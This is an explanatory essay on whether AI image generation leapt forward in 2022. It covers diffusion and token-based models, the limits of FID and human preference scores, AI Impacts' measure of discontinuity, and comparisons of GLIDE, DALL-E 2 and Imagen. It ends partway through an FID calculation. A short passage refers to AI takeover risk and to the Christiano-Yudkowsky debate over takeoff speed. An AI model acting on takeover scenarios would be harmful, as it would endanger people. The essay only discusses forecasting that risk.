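# Public reaction and measured progress in AI art in 2022

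## AI image generators, public access and how a jump in progress is measured

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The first modern examples, from the mid-2010s, made small pictures (32 by 32 pixels in the earliest system, from 2015), and for years afterwards such models often distorted objects or put them in impossible places. In 2022 several far better systems appeared within a few months, an image from one of them won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and artists protested. To many people, AI art seemed to have arrived all at once. Whether the technology itself jumped forward that year or the public had only just gained access to it depends on how these programs work, what "better" means for a picture, and how large an improvement must be to count as a jump.

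### How the programs turn words into pictures

A text-to-image model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers collect captioned pictures, largely from the web, and run them through the network in batches. After each batch, they adjust the parameters to bring the output a little closer to what it should have been. Captions with the word "hedgehog" tend to come with pictures of hedgehogs, so over enough examples the parameters come to encode the connection without anyone writing a rule for what a hedgehog looks like.

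From 2016 many researchers used generative adversarial networks, which Maerten and Soydaner (2024), in *From paintbrush to pixel*, describe as a contest in which one network produces images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Researchers mostly trained the text-to-image versions on fairly small collections of captioned pictures. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, asked whether small datasets and small models were limiting progress. To find out, they built OpenAI's DALL-E (now often called DALL-E 1), which had 12 billion parameters, and trained it on 250 million image-caption pairs.

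DALL-E 1 generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. A first network compresses each picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a 32-by-32 grid of tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values. The caption, split into word fragments, goes in front of these 1,024 picture tokens. A second network, a transformer (the design behind language models), learns to predict each token in the sequence from the ones before it. To make a new picture, the program starts with the caption and picks picture tokens one at a time, each based on the caption and the tokens already picked. A decoder then turns the grid back into pixels. The compression loses fine detail such as the texture of fur or the lettering on a shopfront. Results also vary between attempts, so for their published samples Ramesh and colleagues generated 512 candidates per caption and used CLIP, a separate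 network that scores how well an image matches a text, to pick the best.

A diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, whereas a token-by-token model settles one patch before moving on to the next. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) add random noise to a real picture in small steps until only static remains, and train a network to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a new picture, the model starts with pure static and repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. GLIDE did this 150 times for its sample pictures, at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, and a second diffusion model then enlarged the result.

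One further trick, guidance, matters later for measurement. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, with the caption and without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without caption + s × (estimate with caption − estimate without caption)

When s is 1, this is the ordinary captioned estimate. Raising s makes the pictures look more realistic and match the prompt more closely, but also makes them less varied.

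Later systems kept diffusion but changed the steps around it. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) presents DALL-E 2, in which one network turns the caption into a list of numbers summarising what the image should contain, in the format CLIP uses. A diffusion model then generates an image to match those numbers. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which takes much less computation.

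The main systems, in order:

- January 2021: OpenAI announces DALL-E 1.
- December 2021: OpenAI publishes GLIDE.
- April 2022: OpenAI unveils DALL-E 2.
- May 2022: Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, presents Imagen.
- July 2022: Midjourney, a company, releases its generator of the same name.
- August 2022: Stability AI, another company, releases Stable Diffusion.

### Four things that can change suddenly

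Some of those dates mark when researchers described a system, and others mark when outsiders could use one. Frontier capability is the best performance any existing system can reach, released or not. Accessible capability is the best performance a member of the public can get at a given date without special permission or skill. The two can differ even within a single project. OpenAI's full GLIDE model had 3.5 billion parameters, but the version whose weights it published had 300 million and was trained on a filtered dataset that excluded pictures of people.

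Public attention (news stories, searches, talk) and social effects, such as changes in illustrators' commissions or art contest rules, can change at different times from technical progress and public access. A sudden change in any one of these four is not by itself evidence of a sudden change in the others.

An invention can cause a large jump on one measure of progress and little change on another. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, illustrates this with the cotton gin, the machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists measures that a new gin might change: cotton ginned per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per day by actual users, the number of gins in use, and the value of cotton. A large jump in the first could barely affect the last. Penicillin is a real example. According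 to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which collects historical cases, the drug produced no jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis.

### What the quality scores measure

The usual automatic score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, where lower is better. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, follows the idea back to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet on the distance between two probability laws; its use on images dates from 2017. The evaluator takes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones and passes all of them through Inception, a network built to sort photographs into categories, which converts each image into 2,048 numbers. The evaluator then computes the average of those numbers in each set (μ) and how they vary together (the covariance, Σ).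 As Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, write it, with r for real and g for generated:

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

If each image were described by one number instead of 2,048, the distance would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if that number averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2 in the real photographs, and 6 with a standard deviation of 1 in the generated images, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

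For text-to-image models, the real images normally come from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions that people wrote. Nichol and colleagues generated images for 30,000 of the captions and compared them with the whole validation set. A test is zero-shot if the model has not trained specifically on the test's dataset, though some earlier work used the term more narrowly, for generating categories of object held out of the training data. A model in a zero-shot test may still have seen some of the test images. About 21% of the MS-COCO validation images were in DALL-E 1's training data, without their captions. Ramesh and colleagues removed these images from the test and found no significant change in the score.

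FID has well-known weaknesses. It ignores captions, so it doesn't penalize an attractive picture of the wrong thing. It also compares only averages and covariances, so sets of images that differ in every other respect can score as nearly identical. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) tuned 512 images of visual noise to match the averages and covariances of real photographs. The noise scored 24.7, while genuine photographs scored 58.6 (lower is better). Image generators don't produce noise like that, but a more practical problem is that networks like Inception respond more to texture than to shape. *Human Preference Score* (2023) suggests that this makes them likely to miss misshapen objects, such as malformed hands, that human viewers notice.

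The score also depends on the number of images. When Chen compared real images with other real images, the score was 24.3 with 2,000 images on each side and 1.99 with 25,000. According to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026), this kind of bias can affect comparisons between models even at the sample sizes researchers use in practice. Resizing or compressing the files also shifts the score, even though the images look almost the same.

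The guidance setting also affects FID. Nichol and colleagues reported GLIDE's FID at a guidance setting of 1.5 because that gave the best score, but used 3.0 in their tests with human judges. The published score therefore comes from pictures that were more varied and less polished than the ones people preferred. At very low scores, FID no longer works as a measure of realism. On ImageNet, another standard photo collection, Yang and colleagues report that real validation photographs score 1.68 and many recent generators score around 1.5 or below, yet people can still tell the generated images from real ones. FID is most reliable for detecting large differences between models that researchers tested in the same way.

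The other common measure is the preference rate, the share of paired comparisons in which human judges choose one model's image over another's. For GLIDE, judges picked the image that was more photorealistic or that better matched a caption. A tie counted as half a win for each side, and each result used 1,000 comparisons. The DALL-E 2 team added a test of diversity, in which judges chose between two grids of 16 images. Its margins of error were about three percentage points either way.

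Preference rates capture what FID misses, but they are hard to compare. DALL-E 1's figures came from a best-of-five vote, which makes an advantage look bigger. If five independent judges each prefer model A with a probability of 70%, the majority will prefer it 84% of the time. A high rate may also reflect a weak opponent. Measuring progress in 2022 requires comparing models over time, which Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, consider almost infeasible with such rankings because the opponents keep changing.

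Only 20 of the 37 papers in their survey included human evaluation, and none reported how far the judges agreed with each other. Many used fewer than 100 images per model, although a stable ranking took more than 500 in the survey team's own experiment. More specific wording for the questions and answers raised agreement on realism from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

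Both measures mostly test whether a picture could pass for an ordinary photograph, but the public argument in 2022 was about art. A convincing oil painting of a dragon, for example, would not improve an FID score against MS-COCO.

### Measuring a jump in years

To decide whether an improvement was a jump, one needs an expectation to compare it with. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as progress far above what the past trend would have predicted, and measures it by how many years early the progress came:

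discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large, so this one is moderate. In this sense, a jump in frontier capability is a departure from the earlier trend, regardless of how impressive the new pictures are.

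The subtraction at the end prevents catch-up progress from counting as a discontinuity. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once, it has only caught up with its trend, so the discontinuity is zero.

The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on how the past rate of progress is calculated. AI Impacts uses the average progress between the first and last points of whatever stretch of history a researcher judges relevant. It requires at least two earlier points and normally treats the trend as either linear or exponential. The steamship *Great Eastern* was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. For this reason, the group calls a jump "robust" only when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke with it.

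The ten-year cut-off is hard to reach in a young field that moves fast. AlexNet, the 2012 network that greatly improved computers' ability to label photographs, did not reach it, because error rates had already been falling quickly in the previous two years of competition results. Text-to-image generation was about seven years old in 2022. An advance there could come three years early and astonish everyone who saw it, but still fall well short of ten years, so the number of years an advance is early is more informative than the label.

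### Where the question comes from

AI Impacts began collecting cases of sudden progress to learn whether AI was likely to leap on its way to human-level ability, not to study art. The answer affects which futures are plausible and which precautions make sense now. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* describes the worry that someone or something could take over the world. The post says this is possible without a sudden step in technology, but less likely. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* covers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It concludes that no argument the group has seen justifies giving AGI a higher chance of a large discontinuity than the very low rate for technologies in general, though the group still considers the question open.

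AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have debated at length whether AI progress will be gradual, as Christiano argues, or sudden, as Yudkowsky does. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff: world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano still gives the fast version about a one-in-three chance. Gradual change can also be fast, so *will ai undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is continuous but fast.

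Christiano's test uses an economic effect as a proxy for technical progress, and *a slow takeoff might still look fast* objects to this. AI could improve smoothly for years while remaining a small part of the economy. Once it grew large enough to matter, world output would rise sharply without a leap in the technology.

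## Three explanations of why AI art seemed to arrive suddenly

People who tried to explain the surprise of 2022 disagreed about whether the technology had improved suddenly or only its effects had been sudden. The visibility explanation is that laboratories held back good systems, so the public saw several years of progress at once. The capability explanation is that machines in 2021 and 2022 became able to do things that earlier progress gave no reason to expect. The threshold explanation is that quality rose steadily until the pictures were worth sharing or buying. Hardly anyone relied on only one explanation. Aditya Ramesh, the inventor of DALL-E, for example, gave reasons for two of them in a single interview.

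### Progress out of sight

A team at OpenAI had a new version of DALL-E running by late 2021, according to MIT Technology Review's *Generative AI is changing everything*, but the public first saw its pictures in April 2022. The next month Google announced Imagen and another model, Parti. The Conversation's *AI art is everywhere right now* described a "supposedly" much better system, but outsiders had little way to check this because Google released neither model. Some delay is normal in the field. The machine-learning researcher Irpan (2022) wrote that, as a rule, a model has probably existed for a month or more by the time its paper is public.

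In *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (2022), the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose complained that AI progress used to be obvious mostly to insiders who kept up with papers and conferences. He wrote that companies were building many of their biggest models internally, on private data, with only their own staff to test them.

Still, a delay of a few months can't make several years of progress seem to arrive at once. The visibility account can explain that only if people compared new pictures with the last AI picture they happened to have seen. VentureBeat's *Two years after DALL-E debut, its inventor is surprised by impact* (2023) recounts that OpenAI introduced DALL-E 1 in January 2021 with a research paper and a controlled website demonstration. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, told VentureBeat that this first system was "interesting but not accessible". Someone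 who missed both DALL-E 1 and GLIDE would have compared the pictures of 2022 with much older ones.

The best evidence for this account is which programs people used. In July 2021 the engineer Boris Dayma built DALL-E Mini, an open imitation of DALL-E 1, for a competition. Its pictures were worse than DALL-E 2's, but it later became a popular source of memes, so people weren't choosing programs on quality alone. Inverse attributed its popularity largely to ease of access.

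Stable Diffusion is a similar case. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison described it as much like DALL-E except that "they released the whole thing". Six days after the release, he listed a Photoshop plugin in development, instructions for running the model on an Apple laptop, and a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* that a user had turned into rough 3D animation. Another user had given the model a crude drawing of a domed city and got back a detailed painting with the same layout. Willison had never been able to get an exact composition from DALL-E with text alone. So the release also gave ordinary users new abilities, whether or not the best system had improved that week.

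Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the same difference between inside and outside views, though for language models. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Fridman said that progress seemed to him to come in leaps. Altman answered that to him "it all feels pretty continuous". OpenAI had deliberately shown the world GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of working in secret until GPT-5, and Altman wondered whether it should release in even smaller steps. This helps the visibility account less than it seems to. Fridman had been able to follow the intermediate versions and felt the leaps anyway, so secrecy can't be the only cause of them. (Altman also has an interest in describing his company's progress as smooth.)

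### A break in the technology

People inside the laboratory were surprised too, which secrecy can't explain. Ramesh had expected DALL-E 2 to be only an update of DALL-E. He told VentureBeat that when his colleague Alex Nichol first tried guidance, which exaggerates the caption's influence at each step, "none of us were expecting such a drastic improvement". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, told the same outlet that diffusion was a breakthrough most people in the area did not see coming.

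Irpan thought the jump looked discontinuous and attributed it to the switch from adversarial networks, which had dominated image generation, to diffusion, an entirely different approach. When a new approach appears, many people try it on their own problems, and some solve things that used to be hard. Irpan guessed that the technology was only about a third of the way up its curve.

Mostaque said in a November 2022 interview, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, that language models had gone from 80% "there" to 90%, while images had gone from about 10% to 80% and then 90%. These percentages are a figure of speech. His own misjudgment is better evidence of the change, because he was funding open-source AI art at the time and had expected this quality to take at least another year.

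*The Weird and Wonderful World of AI Art*, an essay written in about January 2022, before DALL-E 2 appeared, dates the break earlier, to 2021. It compares pictures from pre-2021 techniques with pictures that people made in 2021 using CLIP, DALL-E and related tools, and its author doubts that most AI researchers would have thought the newer ones possible. If the main change came in 2021, the capability account does not by itself explain why most of the public noticed in 2022. The essay also complicates the visibility account, because it describes websites where people who couldn't program were already making such pictures.

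A technique can surprise experts without breaking the overall trend. The number of transistors on a chip grew along a fairly steady curve for decades, but engineers sustained that growth through a series of separate inventions, each of which eventually reached its limits. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art*, diffusion lay dormant until two graduate students made the technical advances that revived it. When a new method starts out worse than the old one and then overtakes it, the best results may not jump suddenly but may instead improve faster from then on. Not all experts were surprised, either. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told VentureBeat that this future had been visibly on its way for years, and recalled telling a journalist so in 2016.

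### Good enough to use

Ramesh's other explanation was about usefulness. He told VentureBeat he had known the technology would reach a point where it mattered to consumers, and was surprised only by how soon it did. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, described the general pattern to Roose, saying that AI systems can turn from "adorable and useless toys" into powerful products in a surprisingly short time. In this threshold account, a picture with a mangled face is of little use to most people, and making the face slightly less mangled doesn't help much, but a further improvement of the same size makes the picture usable.

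A product has to reach thresholds of speed and price as well as quality. Mostaque told Weights & Biases that Stable Diffusion took off because it was the first model "good enough, fast enough, and cheap enough that anyone can run". Few people would have used a model that needed an hour on a rented supercomputer to make a picture of the same quality. This makes the threshold account more plausible, but also harder to separate from the visibility account, because a lower price also gives more people access.

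OpenAI's staff seem to have recognized a threshold before the public had any access. Altman told MIT Technology Review that the company usually built something and then used it for a while to work out what it was for, but that everyone involved could see the new DALL-E was the product without doing this. He also called it the first AI technology to catch on "with regular people". *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (2026) reports a similar claim about programming. In Willison's view, coding agents, which write and run software largely by themselves, became good enough for real work in November 2025, but this took a little while to become clear.

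The weakness of this account is that whenever a product catches on, anyone can say afterwards that it had just crossed the quality threshold. Testing the idea requires a case in which access stayed the same while quality improved, or people who said beforehand what quality they needed. DALL-E Mini comes close to the first, since it dates from July 2021 but became famous only in 2022, and Dayma has spoken of a "viral threshold". It also shows that a joke image, such as Yoda robbing a liquor store, needs far less quality than a book cover.

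### The same dispute about AI in general

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about superhuman AI, but parts of their exchange apply almost unchanged to AI art. Christiano's case for gradual progress, as Astral Codex Ten summarizes it, rests partly on common sense. If a team can build something impressive now, somebody could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and people would have found that fairly impressive too. AI art looks like a counterexample, unless earlier versions existed and few people saw them.

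Christiano addressed such cases in an online discussion of the debate, writing that new technologies usually start out worse than what they replace. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new technology overtakes the old one, but in a large field people notice and invest well before that, so forecasters have two curves to extrapolate. The technologies that still seem to arrive suddenly come mostly from big private projects that are kept quiet for a while. A team might put in 20 person-years of work before its first announcement, and outsiders see a discontinuity because they couldn't follow the results as they improved. Christiano thought even this was quickly becoming less common.

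That is the general form of the visibility explanation, and both parts of it fit AI art. Diffusion was a minor research topic for years, and OpenAI had DALL-E 2 before showing it to anyone outside the company. That delay lasted months rather than years, roughly as expected if long private projects were disappearing.

Yudkowsky had made a different objection in September 2021, while going through Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he grants that precursors nearly always exist and that one can always find a continuous step in the process. But "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways," he writes. His example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. No news story one tenth as large had appeared a year earlier, and even if a smaller attack had come first, the world would not have responded to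 the two in proportion to their size.

Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, came before AlphaFold 2, but in Yudkowsky's view only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, contained little that was new but still broke the trend in Go performance. The two examples support different explanations, because AlphaFold 2, as he describes it, crossed a threshold of usefulness, while AlphaGo was a jump in measured skill.

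Astral Codex Ten illustrates the threshold explanation with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a better benchmark score. When it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Someone who later finds the right measure sees the same rate of growth in both years.

Christiano's essay contains an answer to this, which he developed to explain why humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make a huge difference to those abilities. Features that nobody is optimizing often change abruptly. AI developers will optimize for usefulness, so he expects it to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this was an argument from ignorance, which assumed smooth progress by default because the circumstances were different. Christiano's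 principle may instead predict a jump for AI art. Before 2022, researchers mostly tuned their models to produce images that resembled photographs and matched captions, not images that an illustrator's client would pay for, so that kind of usefulness could change quickly.

### A worked illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that picture quality has a single scale, and that the best system in any laboratory starts at 40 and gains 10 points a year. The public also starts with a system at 40, but gets nothing better for two years. Then the laboratory releases its best system, which is now at 60. Users see a jump of 20 points in a day, while researchers have seen quality rise steadily from 40 to 50 to 60. AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of zero, because a gain of 20 points at 10 a year takes two years, and two years have passed.

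We can now add 100 potential users, each of whom will use the program only if it reaches a minimum quality. In one version these minimums are bunched, with 2 people needing 40, 6 needing 50, 50 needing 60, 32 needing 70, and 10 needing 80. In the other version they are evenly spread, with 20 people at each of those levels. The table gives the number of users in each version if the public receives every improvement from year 2 onwards.

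| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the best system | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Users: bunched demands, no delay | 2 | 8 | 58 | 90 |
| Users: bunched demands, two-year delay | 2 | 2 | 58 | 90 |
| Users: even demands, no delay | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Users: even demands, two-year delay | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

If people's demands for quality are bunched together and the system is never kept secret, the number of users rises from 8 to 58 in the second year, although quality rises by the same 10 points as in the first. Holding the system back makes the increase only slightly larger, 56 users instead of 50, but they all arrive on the day of release. If demands are spread evenly, the number of users jumps only when the release is delayed. Real users also copy one another, which would make either increase steeper.

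A capability jump would show up in the first row. If the best system went from 50 to 75 in the second year, it would make two and a half years' progress at the old rate in one year, a discontinuity of a year and a half.

### What each account predicts

Each account, taken alone, leads one to expect a different record.

| Evidence | Visibility | Capability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality measurements | The best systems, released or not, stay on their earlier trend | The best systems rise well above the trend | The best systems stay on trend, while use climbs steeply over a narrow range of quality |
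| Access dates | Attention follows releases, even of inferior systems | Attention follows technical advances, even ones that people can only look at | Open but poor tools draw little interest until they improve |
| Artists' protests | Protests follow wide availability, however old the technology | Protests follow the first pictures of the new quality | Protests start where clients begin to accept the pictures in place of paid work |
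| Expert surprise | Insiders expected the pictures and outsiders did not | The quality surprises insiders too | Experts foresaw the quality but not the public's reaction |

The measurements bear mainly on the capability account, since the other two both allow a smooth trend. Separating those two requires cases where access and quality changed at different times. Stable Diffusion is a poor test because it brought free weights, low cost and good pictures at once. The protests are probably the weakest evidence, because artists also objected that developers had trained the models on their work without consent, and that objection doesn't depend on how fast the pictures improved. Expert surprise is useful only if we know what caused it. Ramesh was surprised by the effect of guidance, which counts toward the capability account, and by how soon the pictures became useful, which fits the threshold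 account as well.

The three explanations can all apply at once. In the invented example, suppose a new technique puts the best system one year ahead of its trend, so that it stands at 70 when the laboratory releases it in year 2. The public then sees a jump of 30 points, 20 from the delay and 10 from the technique, and the number of users goes from 2 to 90 if their demands are bunched. DALL-E 2 may have been a mixture of this kind. Guidance worked better than its developers expected, OpenAI kept the model to itself for some months, and its staff could see that they had a product before the public had seen any of its pictures.

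## What measurements of image quality show for 2021 and 2022

The largest measured improvement of the period came with OpenAI's GLIDE, published in December 2021, rather than with DALL-E 2, which the public first saw in April 2022. Human judges' choices show this fairly clearly. FID also shows a larger improvement for GLIDE, but how many years of earlier progress that improvement equals depends heavily on which earlier models one uses to estimate the trend.

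### What human judges preferred

OpenAI asked people to compare each new system's pictures with those of an earlier system. It first compared DALL-E 1 with DF-GAN, an adversarial network that Tao, Tang and colleagues (2020) presented in *DF-GAN* and trained on MS-COCO's own 80,000 training photographs. OpenAI then compared GLIDE with DALL-E 1, and DALL-E 2 with GLIDE. All three tests used captions from MS-COCO, and a score of 50% means a tie.

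| Comparison | More realistic | Better match to caption | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 1 over DF-GAN (majority of five judges) | 90% | 93% | not tested |
| GLIDE over DALL-E 1 | 87% | 69% | not tested |
| DALL-E 2 over GLIDE | 48.9% | 45.3% | 70.5% |

The top row counts majority votes, which exaggerate an advantage. If the five judges voted independently and every pair of pictures was equally hard, each judge preferred DALL-E 1 only about 75% of the time. Under those assumptions, GLIDE's 87% for realism shows the largest improvement of the three.

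GLIDE also won even though the comparison favored DALL-E 1. Nichol and colleagues used CLIP to pick the best of many DALL-E 1 images but took GLIDE's first attempt. Without CLIP's selection, evaluators preferred GLIDE for matching the caption 80% of the time, up from 69%. The two models had the same training data and roughly the same training compute, and GLIDE was less than a third of DALL-E 1's size. Greater scale therefore can't explain the gain, and most of it must have come from the method.

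Much of GLIDE's gain over DALL-E 1 came from sharper images, though. DALL-E 1's compression step blurs fine detail, so Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's pictures through the same compression and repeated the test. The judges still preferred GLIDE, but its share fell from 87% to 66% for realism and from 69% to 61% for matching the caption.

The same paper includes a separate test of guidance, the change to the sampling procedure whose effect surprised Ramesh's team. Nichol and colleagues rated four versions of GLIDE on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. For realism, guidance added 157 points to the full model and 160 points to a version with 300 million parameters. Making the model more than ten times larger added only about 105, so the small model with guidance rated higher than the large model without it. This is good evidence for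 the capability explanation, but it dates the improvement to 2021.

Other researchers noticed the improvement at the time. *Make-A-Scene* (2022), which came out in March, a month before DALL-E 2, says that GLIDE "demonstrates vastly improved results over DALL-E". Few people outside the field could have formed an opinion, because OpenAI had released only a smaller and weaker version of GLIDE.

DALL-E 2's results against GLIDE were much closer. With a margin of error of about three points, its 48.9% for realism is indistinguishable from a tie, and its 45.3% for matching the caption is a small but real loss. DALL-E 2 clearly won on diversity. Ramesh and colleagues tested whether lowering GLIDE's guidance would give it the same variety. With guidance set to 2.0, GLIDE came very close to DALL-E 2 on realism and caption match but still produced less varied pictures, so the guidance setting alone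 doesn't explain DALL-E 2's advantage in diversity.

### What the tests of DALL-E 2 may have missed

The model that amazed people in April 2022 was probably better than its predecessor, and there are several reasons to think OpenAI's test understated its quality.

GLIDE produced pictures 256 pixels wide, and judges in its tests saw them at that size. Ramesh and colleagues followed the same procedure to test DALL-E 2, so their results probably don't reflect the larger size of the finished model's pictures, which were 1,024 pixels wide and had sixteen times as many pixels. At 300 dots per inch, a common printing resolution, a GLIDE picture would be less than an inch across and a DALL-E 2 picture about three and a half. That difference mattered a lot to anyone who wanted a picture to hang or publish. Researchers were already making larger pictures by chaining diffusion models so that each enlarged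 the output of the one before, and DALL-E 2 did the same. Ramesh and colleagues found that complex scenes such as Times Square still lacked detail, and suspected that this was because the first model in the chain worked at only 64 by 64 pixels.

Editing is a weaker reason, because GLIDE could already do related things. DALL-E 2 could make variations on a picture, blend two pictures, or shift a photograph toward a new description, for example from a Victorian house to a modern one. Nichol and colleagues started with a living room generated by GLIDE and added a painting of a corgi, then a coffee table, then a vase of flowers, using one prompt for each. GLIDE could also turn a rough sketch into a realistic picture.

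The public also saw a different version of DALL-E 2 from the one tested. OpenAI trained the production version for longer, on a larger dataset it had filtered for aesthetic quality. Such a filter could easily make pictures more attractive without making them more realistic, and the human comparisons included no question about beauty.

The MS-COCO captions used as prompts also describe things like buses and kitchens, whereas the people sharing DALL-E 2 pictures wanted subjects like otters in spacesuits. Ramesh and colleagues ran one test closer to art, in which GPT-3, a language model, wrote 512 artistic captions and a program trained to predict how people rate photographs for beauty scored the resulting pictures. Guidance raised the scores of both GLIDE and DALL-E 2, but only GLIDE's pictures became less varied. That result repeats the finding about diversity and doesn't point to a large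 improvement in beauty, although an automatic score is a poor substitute for asking people.

### Imagen and harder prompts

Google's tests of Imagen in May 2022 give some indirect evidence about unusual prompts. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, including colours, counting, positions, misspellings and conflicting ideas ("A horse riding an astronaut"). For each prompt, judges saw eight unselected pictures from each of two models and said which set had higher quality and which better matched the prompt. Each category had 25 judges.

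Judges preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for image quality in all 11 categories and for matching the caption in 7. They preferred Imagen to GLIDE for image quality in 10 categories and for matching the caption in 8.

By these counts, Imagen did not do noticeably worse against DALL-E 2 than against GLIDE, even though this was the public version of DALL-E 2, which had been trained for longer. Imagen should have done worse if DALL-E 2 had been far better than GLIDE on strange prompts. In the colour category, GLIDE was considerably better than DALL-E 2, which tended to mix up which object had which colour. Ramesh and colleagues had reported the same weakness, using the example of a red cube on top of a blue one. Counts of categories don't show how large each win was, so they can't rule out a moderate improvement from GLIDE to DALL-E 2, but they make a large one less likely.

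A test on everyday captions can miss an improvement that is obvious on harder ones, as Imagen's development showed. Saharia and colleagues compared two ways of processing the prompt, one using CLIP and the other using T5, a large language model trained only on text. The two versions had similar automatic scores on the everyday captions of MS-COCO, but judges preferred the T5 version in all 11 categories of DrawBench, which has harder prompts.

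Saharia and colleagues also compared Imagen's pictures with real photographs. When judges were asked which looked more real, they chose Imagen's picture 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. The figure rose to 43.9% for prompts without people. Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100 for matching the caption, and the real photographs scored 91.9. Google ran these tests on its own model. If the results are right, Imagen was a second real advance in frontier capability in spring 2022, about a month after DALL-E 2, though the public could not try it.

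### The FID record

Researchers had reported FID for text-to-image models since 2017, so it allows comparison over a longer period. Most of the scores below come from tables in Nichol et al., Ramesh et al., and Saharia et al. CogView's score comes from *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), the paper on Google's Parti, and Parti's score comes from Maerten and Soydaner. "Trained" means the model had learned from MS-COCO's training photographs before the test.

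| Model | Date | Trained | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 2017 | 35.49 | |
| DM-GAN | 2019 | 32.64 | |
| DF-GAN | 2020 | 21.42 | |
| DALL-E 1 | January 2021 | | about 28 |
| XMC-GAN | January 2021 | 9.33 | |
| CogView | May 2021 | | 27.1 |
| LAFITE | November 2021 | 8.12 | 26.94 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | | 10.39 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | | 7.27 |
| Parti | June 2022 | 3.22 | 7.23 |

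In the zero-shot column, scores barely changed during most of 2021, fell by more than half with GLIDE, and then improved in smaller steps. DALL-E 2 improved on GLIDE's score by 1.85 points. For comparison, GLIDE's score changed by 0.65 when Nichol and colleagues removed the test photographs that resembled its training data, largely because FID depends on the number of images.

AI Impacts' formula turns these steps into years. The simplest trend runs from AttnGAN in 2017 to DF-GAN in 2020:

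past yearly rate = (35.49 − 21.42) ÷ 3 = 4.69 points a year

GLIDE came 11 months after DALL-E 1, or 0.92 years, and DALL-E 2 came four months after GLIDE, or 0.33 years. Since lower scores are better, the improvement is the old score minus the new one:

GLIDE: (28 − 12.24) ÷ 4.69 − 0.92 = 2.4 years

DALL-E 2: (12.24 − 10.39) ÷ 4.69 − 0.33 = 0.06 years, or about three weeks

A straight line is a slightly silly trend for FID, because it would reach a perfect score of zero in about 2025 and then have to go below it. A logarithmic scale assumes instead that scores fall by the same percentage every year, which here is about 15.5%. The calculation then uses the natural logarithms of the scores:

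past yearly rate = ln(35.49 ÷ 21.42) ÷ 3 = 0.168

GLIDE: ln(28 ÷ 12.24) ÷ 0.168 − 0.92 = 4.0 years

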